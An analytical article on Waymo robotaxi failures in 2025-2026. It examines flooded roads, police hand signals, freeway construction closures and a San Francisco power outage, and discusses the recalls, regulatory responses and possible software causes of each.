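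Misjudging the depth of flood water by about 20 cm could be enough for a car to end up in a creek instead of just getting wet. Waymo's San Antonio fleet consisted of Jaguar I-PACEs, which weigh a little over two tonnes and cover about nine square metres of road. By a rough calculation, each 10 cm of water above the car's floor pushes it up with a force equal to the weight of about 0.9 tonnes, so about 25 cm would float it, at least until water leaked in. The tyres lose much of their grip before that, and a current can then push the car sideways.

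Stopping in a lane is also risky, especially on faster roads. At 40 mph on a wet road, a driver may need 60 or 70 metres to notice a stationary car and stop behind it, and in heavy rain the driver may not see that far ahead. This risk may explain why the defect affected only faster roads, though Waymo hasn't confirmed it. Waymo described a car that slowed and carried on rather than braking hard and sliding in, which suggests the car didn't detect the water too late to stop.

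### How "slow and proceed" can win

Suppose an ADS compares the expected loss from stopping with that from driving on. Call the chance that the water is impassable *p*, the loss from driving into impassable water *F*, and the loss from stopping *S*. If crossing passable water causes no loss, the expected loss from driving on is *p* × *F*, so driving on has the lower expected loss when *p* × *F* is less than *S*.

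Let *F* be 100 units. Stopping might bring a 1% chance of an equally bad crash from behind, which adds 1 unit, and the delay to everyone might add another, so *S* is 2. The car should then drive on only if the chance of impassable water is below 2%. If the real chance is 10%, driving on has an expected harm of 10 units and the car should stop, but one bad estimate can reverse that decision.

| What the ADS gets wrong | *p* | *F* | *S* | Expected cost of driving on | Choice |
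|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 100 | 2 | 10 | Stop |
| It thinks impassable water is less likely than it is | 1% | 100 | 2 | 1 | Drive on |
| It treats a flood as little worse than a deep puddle | 10% | 10 | 2 | 1 | Drive on |
| It puts too high a cost on stopping | 10% | 100 | 15 | 10 | Drive on |

These numbers are invented, and Waymo's ADS may not contain any such calculation, but training can lead to the same errors. Nearly all the water a robotaxi meets is shallow enough to cross, so a system that learned from ordinary wet roads could easily learn to assign impassable water a 1% probability. The chance that water is impassable is far higher beside a creek during a flash flood. Fox Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* noted that two flash flood warnings with a "considerable" threat level were in effect in the San Antonio area that day. A local driver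 who had heard them would have been more suspicious of the same water.

Slowing down can make driving on seem safer than it is. A lower speed helps the tyres grip in shallow water, and on the approach it gives the sensors more time, which is useful as long as the car is still prepared to stop. But a slow car can still float, and it spends longer in the current. The San Antonio car seems to have slowed down and kept going in a flood, as it reasonably could in a puddle.

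The comparison also leaves out better options. A car that detects the water early enough could turn into a side street or pull over and wait, which would make stopping much less risky. So one remedy is for the ADS to look further ahead and plan a way out sooner, without changing how it weighs a flood against a crash.

A priority error fits Waymo's description best, because the ADS registered that the water might be impassable and still ranked driving on above stopping. The main alternative is a perception gap about depth, since "detected" doesn't specify how deep the ADS thought the water was. If the ADS put the chance of impassable water at almost nothing, better depth estimates would help more than a new ranking of goals. If it estimated a substantial chance, the ranking is at fault. The public can't check because Waymo hasn't released the part of the log that records this estimate.

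### Limits by weather and map

Waymo's interim remedy, which it applied to the whole fleet on 20 April, changed neither of these things. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to further restrict when and where its cars could drive, so that fewer would meet flooded fast roads. A car that did meet one could still make the same mistake.

Waymo had already paused its Bay Area service in December 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. But one of its cars was on the road in San Antonio during the April storm. If the local warnings came before the car reached the water, Waymo's operations staff had a chance to prevent the accident by pausing service, without relying on the car's software.

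A remedy of this kind works only if the company knows about the flood before its cars reach it. More than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May. *Waymo expands pause to four cities as robotaxis keep driving into floods* (O'Kane, 2026) cites local reports of a Waymo car that drove through a flooded street and then got stuck for about an hour. Waymo said that an empty car had "encountered a flooded road and stopped". Footage showed one car standing in water almost up to its headlights, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). If that car stopped because of the flood, it stopped too late to stay out of deep water.

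Waymo said that only one car needed recovery in Atlanta but that the flood had "temporarily waylaid" a handful of others, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026). Rachel Knudsen, a passenger in a Waymo car that day, told a local station that her car got past one pool of water, then headed for another without slowing as much as she expected and hit it. She said the water wasn't incredibly deep (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Her account is consistent with the defect in the recall report, but a car that slows a little for a shallow pool may also be driving correctly.

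Waymo's interim remedy limited where and when its cars drove but didn't change how they responded to water. In Atlanta, those limits failed to keep the cars away from flood water. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* is therefore slightly inaccurate in concluding that Waymo's software patch had failed. If the Midtown street had a low speed limit, the defect is wider than the one in Waymo's filing, which covers only faster roads.

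Waymo paused service in Atlanta, San Antonio and three other Texas cities. The recall still had no final remedy at that point. NHTSA had told Waymo in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that its report did not include one and that Waymo must file an amended version. Waymo said it was working on further software safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*.

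Customers in San Antonio waited longest for rides to resume. In early May, Texas Public Radio expected service to return there within days, but customers didn't get rides again until September (Karlis, 2026, *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers*). CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported that by then Waymo had made its weather alerts respond faster and updated its software to detect floodwater better and adjust the route. These changes go beyond the interim limits and could be all or part of the final remedy, but it is unclear whether Waymo has filed them with NHTSA as such.

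The September changes don't settle whether the San Antonio car underestimated the water or the ADS ranked its goals wrongly. The focus on better detection suggests that ranking wasn't the only problem, and it may mean Waymo found that the car had underestimated the water. But "adjust the route" could equally describe a new preference for turning away.

### San Francisco, November 2026

On 18 November, a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918. Water from manholes flooded two lanes at Oak and Cole streets. A Waymo car stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). The woman who filmed it complained that the car was blocking the shallowest lane. A passenger elsewhere in the city said his car had pulled over more than ten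 times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support staff.

These cars stopped for water, as the San Antonio car should have, but they caused a traffic jam. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described them as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water. "Unwilling" seems to fit the car on Oak Street better, and policy caution seems the best explanation. In terms of the table, its ADS may have overestimated the chance or consequences of a flood, or underestimated the consequences of stopping. Waymo may have overcorrected after the recall. But the April defect affected faster roads, so the software might have stopped on a city street like this one even before the recall.

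Some cars didn't stop in time. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reported one disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. Mayor Daniel Lurie said at least five Waymo cars had become stuck on flooded streets, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). One of them stopped at a flooded junction with a passenger inside, and staff tried for half an hour before they managed to move it remotely into the right-hand lane. People also misjudged the water, and firefighters rescued two of them from cars stuck in the flood at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards that morning.

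Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm but didn't suspend service until about 11 a.m., after cars had got stuck. When forecasters predicted more storms the following week, it paused the whole Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the expected flooding. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This is the interim remedy on a larger scale, and it is probably the safest choice when a storm is forecast. It wouldn't help much with a burst water main or a downpour that floods the streets before anyone issues a warning.

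## Can a robotaxi follow a police officer's hand signals?

Police officers direct traffic during power cuts and big events, and after crashes, and their signals take precedence over the lights. Waymo can keep its cars off the road when a storm is forecast, but it gets no such warning before an officer starts directing traffic. Its cars follow officers' signals some of the time. On 8 May 2026, one stopped when an officer told it to, then set off too early and crashed. Waymo recalled its fleet in November because of the incident.

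### What the car has to work out

Suppose a robotaxi approaches a junction on a green light. An officer standing in the middle holds up one palm towards it and waves side-street traffic through with the other arm. A human driver would stop without much thought. The robotaxi has to get six things right to do the same.

A robotaxi first has to find the officer among the other people near the junction, then judge whether that person has the authority to direct traffic. A uniform helps, but road workers and crossing guards direct traffic too, and anyone can buy a reflective vest. Hogan asked what a robotaxi should do if someone who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. The answer probably depends on the signal. Obeying a stranger who waves the car through a red light could kill someone, but stopping for a stranger's raised hand usually delays the car by a few seconds. The stranger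 may also have a good reason, as did the person in San Francisco who seemed to wave at a Waymo car near a lit firework.

So a developer might reasonably require more evidence before the ADS obeys a "go" signal than a "stop" signal. This would make the car harder to trick into moving, but also harder for responders to move in a real emergency. It could explain why the Waymo cars at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin didn't move when police and firefighters waved them on.

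The ADS then has to interpret the gesture. A raised arm can be a command to stop or the beginning of a wave, so the ADS often needs a series of images to tell them apart. The signal may not involve a hand, as in California's rolling roadblocks, where an officer signals by weaving a patrol car. The ADS also has to decide whom the gesture is meant for. If it follows a wave meant for cars on the side street, it will drive into the traffic the officer has just released.

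A robotaxi that recognizes an officer's signal to stop must also let it override a green light. The car then has to keep obeying until the officer releases it, even while the officer is dealing with someone else.

A mistake at any of the six steps can make the car do the wrong thing. If each step went right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps were independent, the car would still get about one junction in 17 wrong.

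### The crash of 8 May 2026

The robotaxi that crashed seems to have responded correctly until it moved forward again. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash, drawing on Waymo's recall filing. Officers were directing traffic by hand, and the robotaxi stopped when one of them signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car rolled forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

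NHTSA's *Report 30270-14977* (2026), a crash report that Waymo submitted in May, very likely describes the same event. The match isn't certain because the public version blacks out the day, but in both accounts a Waymo car stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, then moved off after the cross traffic cleared and collided with another car. News coverage of the recall mentions only one collision, and would presumably have mentioned a second if Waymo had had two such crashes in May.

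If the match is right, the crash happened in Austin at 10:01 a.m., and the other driver was following one of the officers' directions to enter the junction. The Waymo car slowed to yield, but the other car's front left side struck its front right side. Waymo reported no injuries, though both cars needed towing.

The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph, according to the report. At that speed a car needs only about a metre to stop once its brakes take hold, so the ADS probably detected the other car very late. The obstruction mentioned in the recall would explain why. An officer standing in the middle of a junction can often see traffic that is hidden from a waiting driver, so a junction that looks clear from the car is a poor reason to overrule the officer.

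The crash report alone is misleading about the cause. It describes a car that stopped and then proceeded "after cross traffic cleared," which sounds like an ordinary driver misjudging a gap. It doesn't mention that an officer had told the robotaxi to stop, or that the car had lost sight of anyone. The recall filing shows that the car had the instruction but failed to retain it.

### Held or released

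A simple rule with two states, held and released, would have kept the car where it was. A stop signal puts the car in the held state, and a wave from the officer releases it. Anything else, including having no view of the officer, leaves the state unchanged. By contrast, a system that reassesses the scene at each moment treats the car as held only while it can detect a stop signal.

| Moment | What the car can observe | System that re-reads the scene | System that remembers |
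|---|---|---|---|
| The officer signals stop | A stop signal | Held, so it waits | Held, so it waits |
| Cross traffic hides the officer | Moving traffic, no signal | Released, but it waits for the traffic | Held, so it waits |
| The traffic clears | An apparently clear junction, no stop signal | Released, so it drives | Held, so it waits |
| The officer waves the car on | A "go" signal | Released, so it drives | Released, so it drives |

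A system that keeps re-reading the officer's signals loses the instruction as soon as traffic hides the officer. Observers would not notice the mistake until the traffic clears, because the same traffic also keeps the car from moving.

An ADS may lose track of an officer's instruction to stop even if it never loses sight of the officer. Once officers have stopped one street, they usually lower that arm and turn to another, as one of the Austin officers may have done to direct the other car. A driver who is still waiting then sees the officer's back and no signal, so an ADS would have to remember the instruction.

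Waymo's sensor fusion encoder, which combines readings over time, can help the ADS keep track of a person briefly hidden behind a van. But even if the ADS tracks the officer perfectly, it might not infer that the order to stop still applies.

This makes missing common sense the most likely explanation. A perception gap fits less well, because a human driver would also have lost sight of the officer. A priority error is also possible, as with the cars in Waymo's school bus filing to NHTSA that set off too early. The ADS on 8 May might have registered that the officer wanted it to wait but prioritized making progress. Only the log would show whether the ADS still had the instruction stored when the car moved.

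### Why memory isn't a complete answer

An officer who has finished directing traffic might leave without waving the stopped cars on. A human driver would notice this, see that the lights were working again and drive on. An ADS that followed the two-state rule literally would keep waiting for a wave and become another blockage.

No single limit on how long the car waits would suit every junction. With too short a limit, the car repeats the 8 May crash whenever an officer holds traffic for longer than usual, while too long a limit leaves drivers stuck behind it after the officer has gone. It would be better for the car to wait until there is evidence that nobody is directing traffic any more, but the ADS would have to recognise that as well. The ADS could request remote assistance when its confidence is low, but it would not do so if it confidently mistook a hidden officer for an absent one.

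Memory also makes recognition errors last longer. Suppose the ADS mistakes a person hailing a taxi for an officer giving a stop signal. A system that continually reinterprets the scene may correct the error a fraction of a second later, but one that stores the signal stays stopped until something clears it.

A false release is more dangerous. An ADS that read the officer's gestures ten times a second and mistakenly detected a "go" signal once in every thousand readings would be 99.9% accurate. During a 30-second wait it would make 300 readings, so if the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false release would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%.

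Engineers can require several matching readings in a row before the car moves, which removes most random errors. This helps much less when the officer's posture is ambiguous or the sun is behind him, because consecutive readings then tend to share the same error. High accuracy on separate images or short clips of gestures is therefore weak evidence that a car will stay stopped for the whole time it should wait. A more realistic test would run for minutes, with two officers, vehicles passing in front of them, and long periods when neither signals to the car.

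### The recall

Waymo filed the recall with NHTSA on 19 November 2026 as 26E087. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), it covers 4,488 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, apparently its entire driverless fleet.

By then the cars already had the new software. Waymo began sending out updates in mid-September, AutoSpies reported, and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times. The first update came about four months after the crash, and the last came exactly 26 weeks after it. Waymo responded to the San Antonio flood on the same day by restricting where its cars could drive. A similar restriction would have been hard to impose after this crash without suspending service, because police can start directing traffic at any junction.

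AutoSpies attributed the late filing partly to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control. This suggests that the two sides had to agree on what a robotaxi should do before they could say whether its behaviour was a defect. It is fairly clear to a human driver that an order to stop lasts until the officer lifts it, but a developer has to specify what counts as lifting it.

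In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a Waymo spokesperson described the November recalls as "standard steps" in refining the technology. The company said it aimed to improve how its cars handle junctions with manual traffic control. It is unclear from this whether the ADS now remembers an officer's instruction or just waits longer before it moves, and the two fixes would fail in different situations.

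### Two cars that stopped for an officer

Waymo's cars do sometimes stop for an officer. One January evening in 2026, a Waymo car in Los Angeles was approaching a green light when it began to slow for a uniformed officer directing traffic, who was standing partly in the road to its right. NHTSA's *Report 30270-13664* (2026), also written by Waymo, describes this as yielding. The car started to change lanes, the light turned yellow, and the car stopped before the junction, partly in the rightmost lane. An SUV behind it swerved left and clipped the Waymo car's rear left corner. Waymo reported no injuries.

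The report doesn't describe the officer's signal, so we can't tell whether this car put his directions ahead of the traffic light, as the one in Austin failed to do. It obeyed him if he was holding traffic back, but if he was waving it through on the green, it stopped against his instructions, perhaps because the ADS treated him as a pedestrian who might step out. A car that slows for anyone standing in the road will often appear to be following a police officer's signals.

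The same problem affects a case from Phoenix on 20 November, two weeks after Waymo finished the update. Police were investigating a serious crash when an empty Waymo car tried to turn right near the scene. According to Waymo's account in Fox 10 Phoenix's *Video shows Waymo car cross police tape in Phoenix*, an officer strung yellow tape from a pole to the bumper of a police SUV while the car was stopped. The tape came loose and fell in front of the car, which inched forward. The officer then stepped in front of the car and signalled it to stop, and it did. But Fox 10 reported that the car drove through the tape and got stuck in the junction.

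Any robotaxi should stop for a person directly in front of it, even one who isn't signaling, so this is a weak test of whether it can read gestures. A better test would have the officer signal from the side of the road, out of the car's path.

The fallen tape is more revealing because, if Waymo's account is right, the ADS seems to have treated the barrier's disappearance as permission to go, much as the Austin car did when the officer disappeared. A driver who had just watched an officer put up the tape would know that the road was still closed. The update may not have covered this case, since it dealt with people directing traffic at junctions, not tape. But an update that only improved how the ADS responds to officers' hand signals would not fix the underlying weakness, which is that it treats the disappearance of a signal as permission to go.

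### Interstate 280, August 2025

A robotaxi can also fail to follow an instruction even when someone has understood it. In August 2025, a grass fire disrupted traffic on Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California, and the highway patrol began turning vehicles back on the freeway. A Waymo car carrying a passenger got stuck while trying to get around stopped cars, according to TechCrunch's *Waymo relies on firefighters and police to bail out stuck robotaxis*. Waymo's remote assistance staff tried and failed to get it moving, then called 911.

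A Waymo employee told a dispatcher that the highway patrol had turned everyone around, but "our car is not able to turn around". TechCrunch obtained a recording of the call, and The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The employee wanted officers to drive the car away and arrange transport for the passenger. A highway patrol officer then spent about 30 minutes moving the car to a park-and-ride lot, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that summarised TechCrunch's reporting.

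Better gesture recognition wouldn't have helped, because the employee on the phone already knew the police wanted the car to turn back. The car couldn't, possibly because it had too little room among the stopped vehicles, or because turning back meant driving the wrong way along a freeway, which an ADS should almost never do. If Waymo's software rules that out, the failure came from a cautious policy. That policy is easy to defend, because misreading one scene could cause a head-on crash at full speed.

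It might be safe enough to let the ADS accept a wrong-way path, but only at low speed and after a remote assistant has confirmed with the police that the road is closed. That would require a reliable way to reach the officers on the scene, who in this case were busy with a fire. Otherwise, someone has to come and drive the car. TechCrunch pointed out that Waymo has a roadside team for this, but that day the company asked the police to do it.

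Police may also direct a robotaxi onto a road where it isn't allowed to drive. Hogan gave the example of a detour that leads onto a highway. This became more likely in November 2026, when Waymo took its cars off freeways across the United States. A car in that position must either depart from the officer's directions or drive outside its operator's limits, and if it stops, it blocks the detour.

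## Why do traffic cones stop some robotaxis and fail to stop others?

In the summer of 2023, the activist group Safe Street Rebel found that it could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The group did this to Cruise and Waymo cars in San Francisco to protest against the companies' expansion, and the cars generally stood still until somebody took the cone off. But in the spring and autumn of 2026, Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed with cones.

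A cone on a car's bonnet doesn't mark anything on the road, but an ADS can't easily ignore it. Every path forward begins with an object touching the front of the car, so probably none passes the onboard collision check. The car can't steer round the cone because the cone moves with it. The cone may also block part of the sensors' view, and a developer has good reason to keep a car still when something unidentified is on top of it. A remote assistant could see the cone through the cameras but couldn't lift it off. Protesters who put cones on robotaxis were probably exploiting a cautious policy, so the tactic would have worked whether or not the ADS could recognise what a cone was for.

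On a freeway, the car can easily avoid hitting the cones, but it also has to stay out of the lane behind them, even though there is plenty of room to drive there.

### What a line of cones means

Road crews usually close a freeway lane with a slanting row of cones that moves traffic out of the lane, followed by a straight row along the lane's edge. The federal manual for road signs and markings recommends that the distance in feet between cones in the straight row be no more than twice the speed limit in mph. At 65 mph, that allows gaps of 130 feet, or about 40 metres. An ADS that treats each cone as a separate obstacle will detect no obstacle in those gaps.

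To recognise the closure, the ADS has to treat the row of cones as a continuous barrier, even though most of it is empty space. It also has to work out which side is closed. A cone looks the same from both sides, so the ADS has to infer this from the slant of the row, the signs before it, the work vehicles and the behaviour of other drivers. When traffic is crawling in one lane and the lane beside it is empty, most people would suspect that the empty lane is closed.

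Some cones don't mark a closure, because crews leave them stacked on the verge, carry them on lorries or forget them after the work is finished. A car that braked for every cone would endanger the traffic behind it. Jacobs pointed out in *Waymo is recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones* that signs and lane layouts also vary from one site to another.

The cones also contradict the stored map, which shows the lane as open and is nearly always right. Suppose crews have closed one lane in every 1,000 that a car approaches, and the ADS flags 95% of the closed lanes but also 1% of the open ones. In 100,000 approaches, it would flag 95 closed lanes and 999 open ones, so only about 9% of its warnings would be right. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer, or a training process, might require a lot of evidence before the car departs from its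 map. Requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but causes the car to miss more closures.

Each additional cone gives the car more evidence that a lane is closed, but at 65 mph the car passes a 40-metre gap between cones in about 1.4 seconds. Remote assistance is slow by comparison, as Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, pointed out in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). If an agent took three seconds to answer, a car at 70 mph would travel more than 90 metres. An agent can help a car that is already in a closed lane, but will often answer too late to keep it out.

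### Thirteen entries in April and May

The first freeway recall, 26E035, covers Waymo cars that entered construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs. In the Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction on 18 May.

A Waymo taking Elliot Slade and his fiancée home from San Mateo to San Francisco that month drove through a construction zone. The lanes were merging and other cars were "all over the place", he recalled in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. There were construction signs and lights, and police in the distance, but the robotaxi sped up. Police chased it until it left the freeway and drove into a residential area. Slade's ride may have been one of the seven on 18 May, but CBS didn't give the date.

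Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. We would expect this if several cars with the same software met the same closure, although Waymo's filing doesn't give exact locations. A company can route its fleet away from a closure once one car has detected it. But if the first car drives through without detecting that the lane is closed, the next car arrives with the same map and makes the same mistake.

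### Two causes in one filing

Waymo's "and/or" in its recall report to NHTSA leaves open whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zones or ranked other hazards above them. Waymo was more specific in the report's chronology, where it wrote that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs and mentioned competing hazards only for the Bay Area.

Recognition is the more likely problem in Phoenix because a ramp closure sign is written in words, so the car doesn't have to infer the closure from a pattern of cones. The ADS may have missed the signs, which would be a perception gap, or read them without connecting them to the ramp ahead. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance and Waymo could have marked them on its maps, so part of the failure lay with the company's operations.

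In the Bay Area, a priority error could have sent a robotaxi across a line of cones. The robotaxi would have been in the last open lane, where drivers were braking and squeezing in from the side, while the lane beyond the cones was empty. If the ADS penalized a collision with a merging car heavily and crossing the cones only lightly, it would have taken the empty lane. Its ranking might even have been right for an instant, since swerving between two cones is better than hitting another car.

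But a priority error doesn't explain how the cars drove once they were in the closed lanes. A car that had knowingly entered a closed lane to avoid a crash should have slowed down and looked for a way out. Waymo wrote that its cars might "drive at speed" in the zones, and Slade said that his accelerated. Slade's account alone is weak evidence, because a frightened passenger may misjudge a car's speed, but both descriptions fit an ADS that treated the closed lane as an open road with no traffic. So the Bay Area cars probably failed to recognise the closure as well, at least once they were inside.

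### The June remedy

Waymo described the remedy in general terms in its original report to NHTSA on 17 June and gave more detail in the amended version of 2 July. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave remote assistance staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

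This remedy addressed both stated causes. Waymo may have found that both contributed, or it may have been unsure and fixed both as a precaution.

The date when freeway driving resumed is less clear. Waymo told NHTSA it was 25 June, nine days after it began installing the new software. But Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return on 29 July. Waymo may have sent cars onto freeways before carrying paying passengers there, though neither source confirms this.

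Waymo tried three remedies in 2026 before it gave up freeway driving altogether, and each time more cars entered closed lanes.

| What Waymo changed | When | Next reported entries |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted freeway driving, then improved its cars' awareness of closures | After the April entries | Seven on 18 May |
| Installed software to recognise construction zones and give them more weight | 16 to 29 June | Eight between 1 October and 6 November |
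| Updated the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" | 6 November | Three on 9 November |

The autumn figures come from Waymo's second freeway recall, 26E086, as reported by Rivers. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of the November update, which includes the phrase "reduce exposure". The phrase suggests that Waymo was trying to keep its cars away from closures, as it did with flood water, instead of teaching them to recognise one. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that were still marked with cones.

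The roughly three-month gap between the June remedy and the first autumn entries might suggest that the new software helped for a while. It could also mean that few cars were using freeways until August, or that they happened to meet fewer closures. Nobody outside Waymo can tell which explanation is right without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly.

### Behind a rolling roadblock

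On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came to a closure that had no cones. The California Highway Patrol was running a rolling roadblock, which it calls a traffic break, so that crews could clear debris. Traffic behind the weaving patrol cars has to match their speed, which leaves an empty stretch of freeway ahead of them where people can work.

Video shows the Waymo passing the traffic that had held back and trying to get round the patrol cars, at one point with its indicator on. Rivers reported that it briefly used the shoulder before police blocked that too. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). The highway patrol said in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) that several officers had to block the car's path with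 their vehicles before it stayed back.

A rolling roadblock is hard to recognise for much the same reason as a line of cones. A single patrol car weaving across four lanes occupies only one or two of them at any moment, so the barrier is apparent only from the car's movement over several seconds. A system that looks for free space will keep finding some, and by the time it has planned a path, the patrol car may be back in the way.

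Hogan was confused when he first met a rolling roadblock, but he slowed down and stayed behind it. He could also have copied the other drivers. The Waymo passed a line of vehicles that were holding back, which should have been a strong clue that something was wrong. It was signalling, which suggests a planned lane change rather than a loss of control, so the ADS may have been treating the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake. That would be a lack of common sense, though other explanations can't be ruled out from a video.

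The June remedy included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when the automated driving system detected that it might be in a construction zone. If Waymo's software applied that condition literally, the improvement wouldn't have applied on Interstate 280, where there were patrol cars but no construction zone. A human driver who had learned to stay behind the police at roadworks would do so elsewhere too.

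Nobody reported a collision, and Hogan expected a Waymo to be good at avoiding people and debris even if it got past. But a crew clearing a freeway assumes the police are holding everyone back. Someone may step into a lane without looking, and a car at freeway speed may not have room to stop.

### California's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department said the latest incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

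Besides the rolling roadblock, the department cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). If that date is right, these three are probably among the eight entries Waymo counted up to 6 November, and the three on 9 November were separate. Hawkins said one car had driven straight into a construction site without braking, which again suggests that it didn't recognise the closure.

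Regulations that California adopted in April made a narrow ban possible. They let the California DMV restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Waymo could therefore keep operating on city streets, where its cars also encounter cones but usually at lower speeds.

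The ban has no end date. To get it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This is hard to show, because a company can test its cars at many closures and still not encounter a layout that they will later fail to handle.

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere else in the country. It had offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, and that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. Potter reported that it also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept, because there were 13 entries in the spring and 11 in the autumn, many of them on the same few days.

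Waymo has a strong commercial reason to return to freeways soon. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Koopman said that airport trips account for much of a robotaxi service's value, and that freeways are the practical way to reach many airports. He welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before.

### The old defect or a new one?

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on 19 November, along with the one about manual traffic control. Wilkins quoted California's Department of Motor Vehicles as describing the freeway defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, but his link leads to Waymo's recall report, so the words are probably Waymo's.

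Unlike the wording of the June recall, this wording puts recognition first, without an "or", and doesn't mention other freeway hazards. This may mean that the June software corrected the ranking of goals but left the cars unable to recognise some closures. But "failing to avoid" could still include a priority error, because a car might recognise a closed lane and still enter it.

The second recall covers 4,488 cars, up from 3,871 in June, and includes Waymo's sixth-generation driving system as well as the fifth. Waymo limited the June recall to cars that could drive on freeways without a human. The sixth-generation cars may have gained that ability later, so their inclusion isn't necessarily evidence of a new defect.

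The best evidence that the old defect remained is that the cars entered coned-off lanes in May and again in October and November. The department treated these events as one continuing problem, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) likewise concluded that the summer fixes hadn't fully solved it. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Waymo said that its cars might enter closed lanes in unusual circumstances. This could mean that the June software handled ordinary closures and failed only on rarer layouts, leaving the October cars with a narrower version of the same weakness. The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether that happened.

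Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told a local station that automated vehicles can identify everything on a road but often "can't understand context". His explanation fits the closed-lane incidents well if the cars detected the cones, but Waymo hasn't published anything confirming that they did.

Waymo still had no software fix for the freeway problem on 30 November, when Rivers reported that it was keeping its cars off freeways until it had one. Hawkins had suggested a week earlier that the cars already had a fix. He may have been thinking of the manual-traffic-control update, which Waymo had finished by then.

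Waymo could find out whether the defect is old or new by replaying its recordings in a simulator. If the software running in October still enters the closed lanes from 18 May, the June remedy didn't work. If it stays out of those lanes but enters the ones from October, the remedy worked on the closures Waymo already knew about but not on others. California's regulators could ask for both results before they let the cars back on the freeway.

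## Why do robotaxis circle, or stop in large numbers at once?

Five months before the seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on 18 May 2026, a much larger group had also failed together. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. By evening, Waymo cars were stopped at dark traffic lights across the city with their hazard lights flashing.

### The San Francisco power cut

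Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. An unsure car can also ask remote assistance to confirm that it may go, and it waits until somebody answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, explains that the company introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. They were reasonable for a single broken light, because a car that mistakes a working light for a dark one may drive through a red.

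The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo (2026) gave a fuller timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. Some lights failed as early as noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars sat at junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

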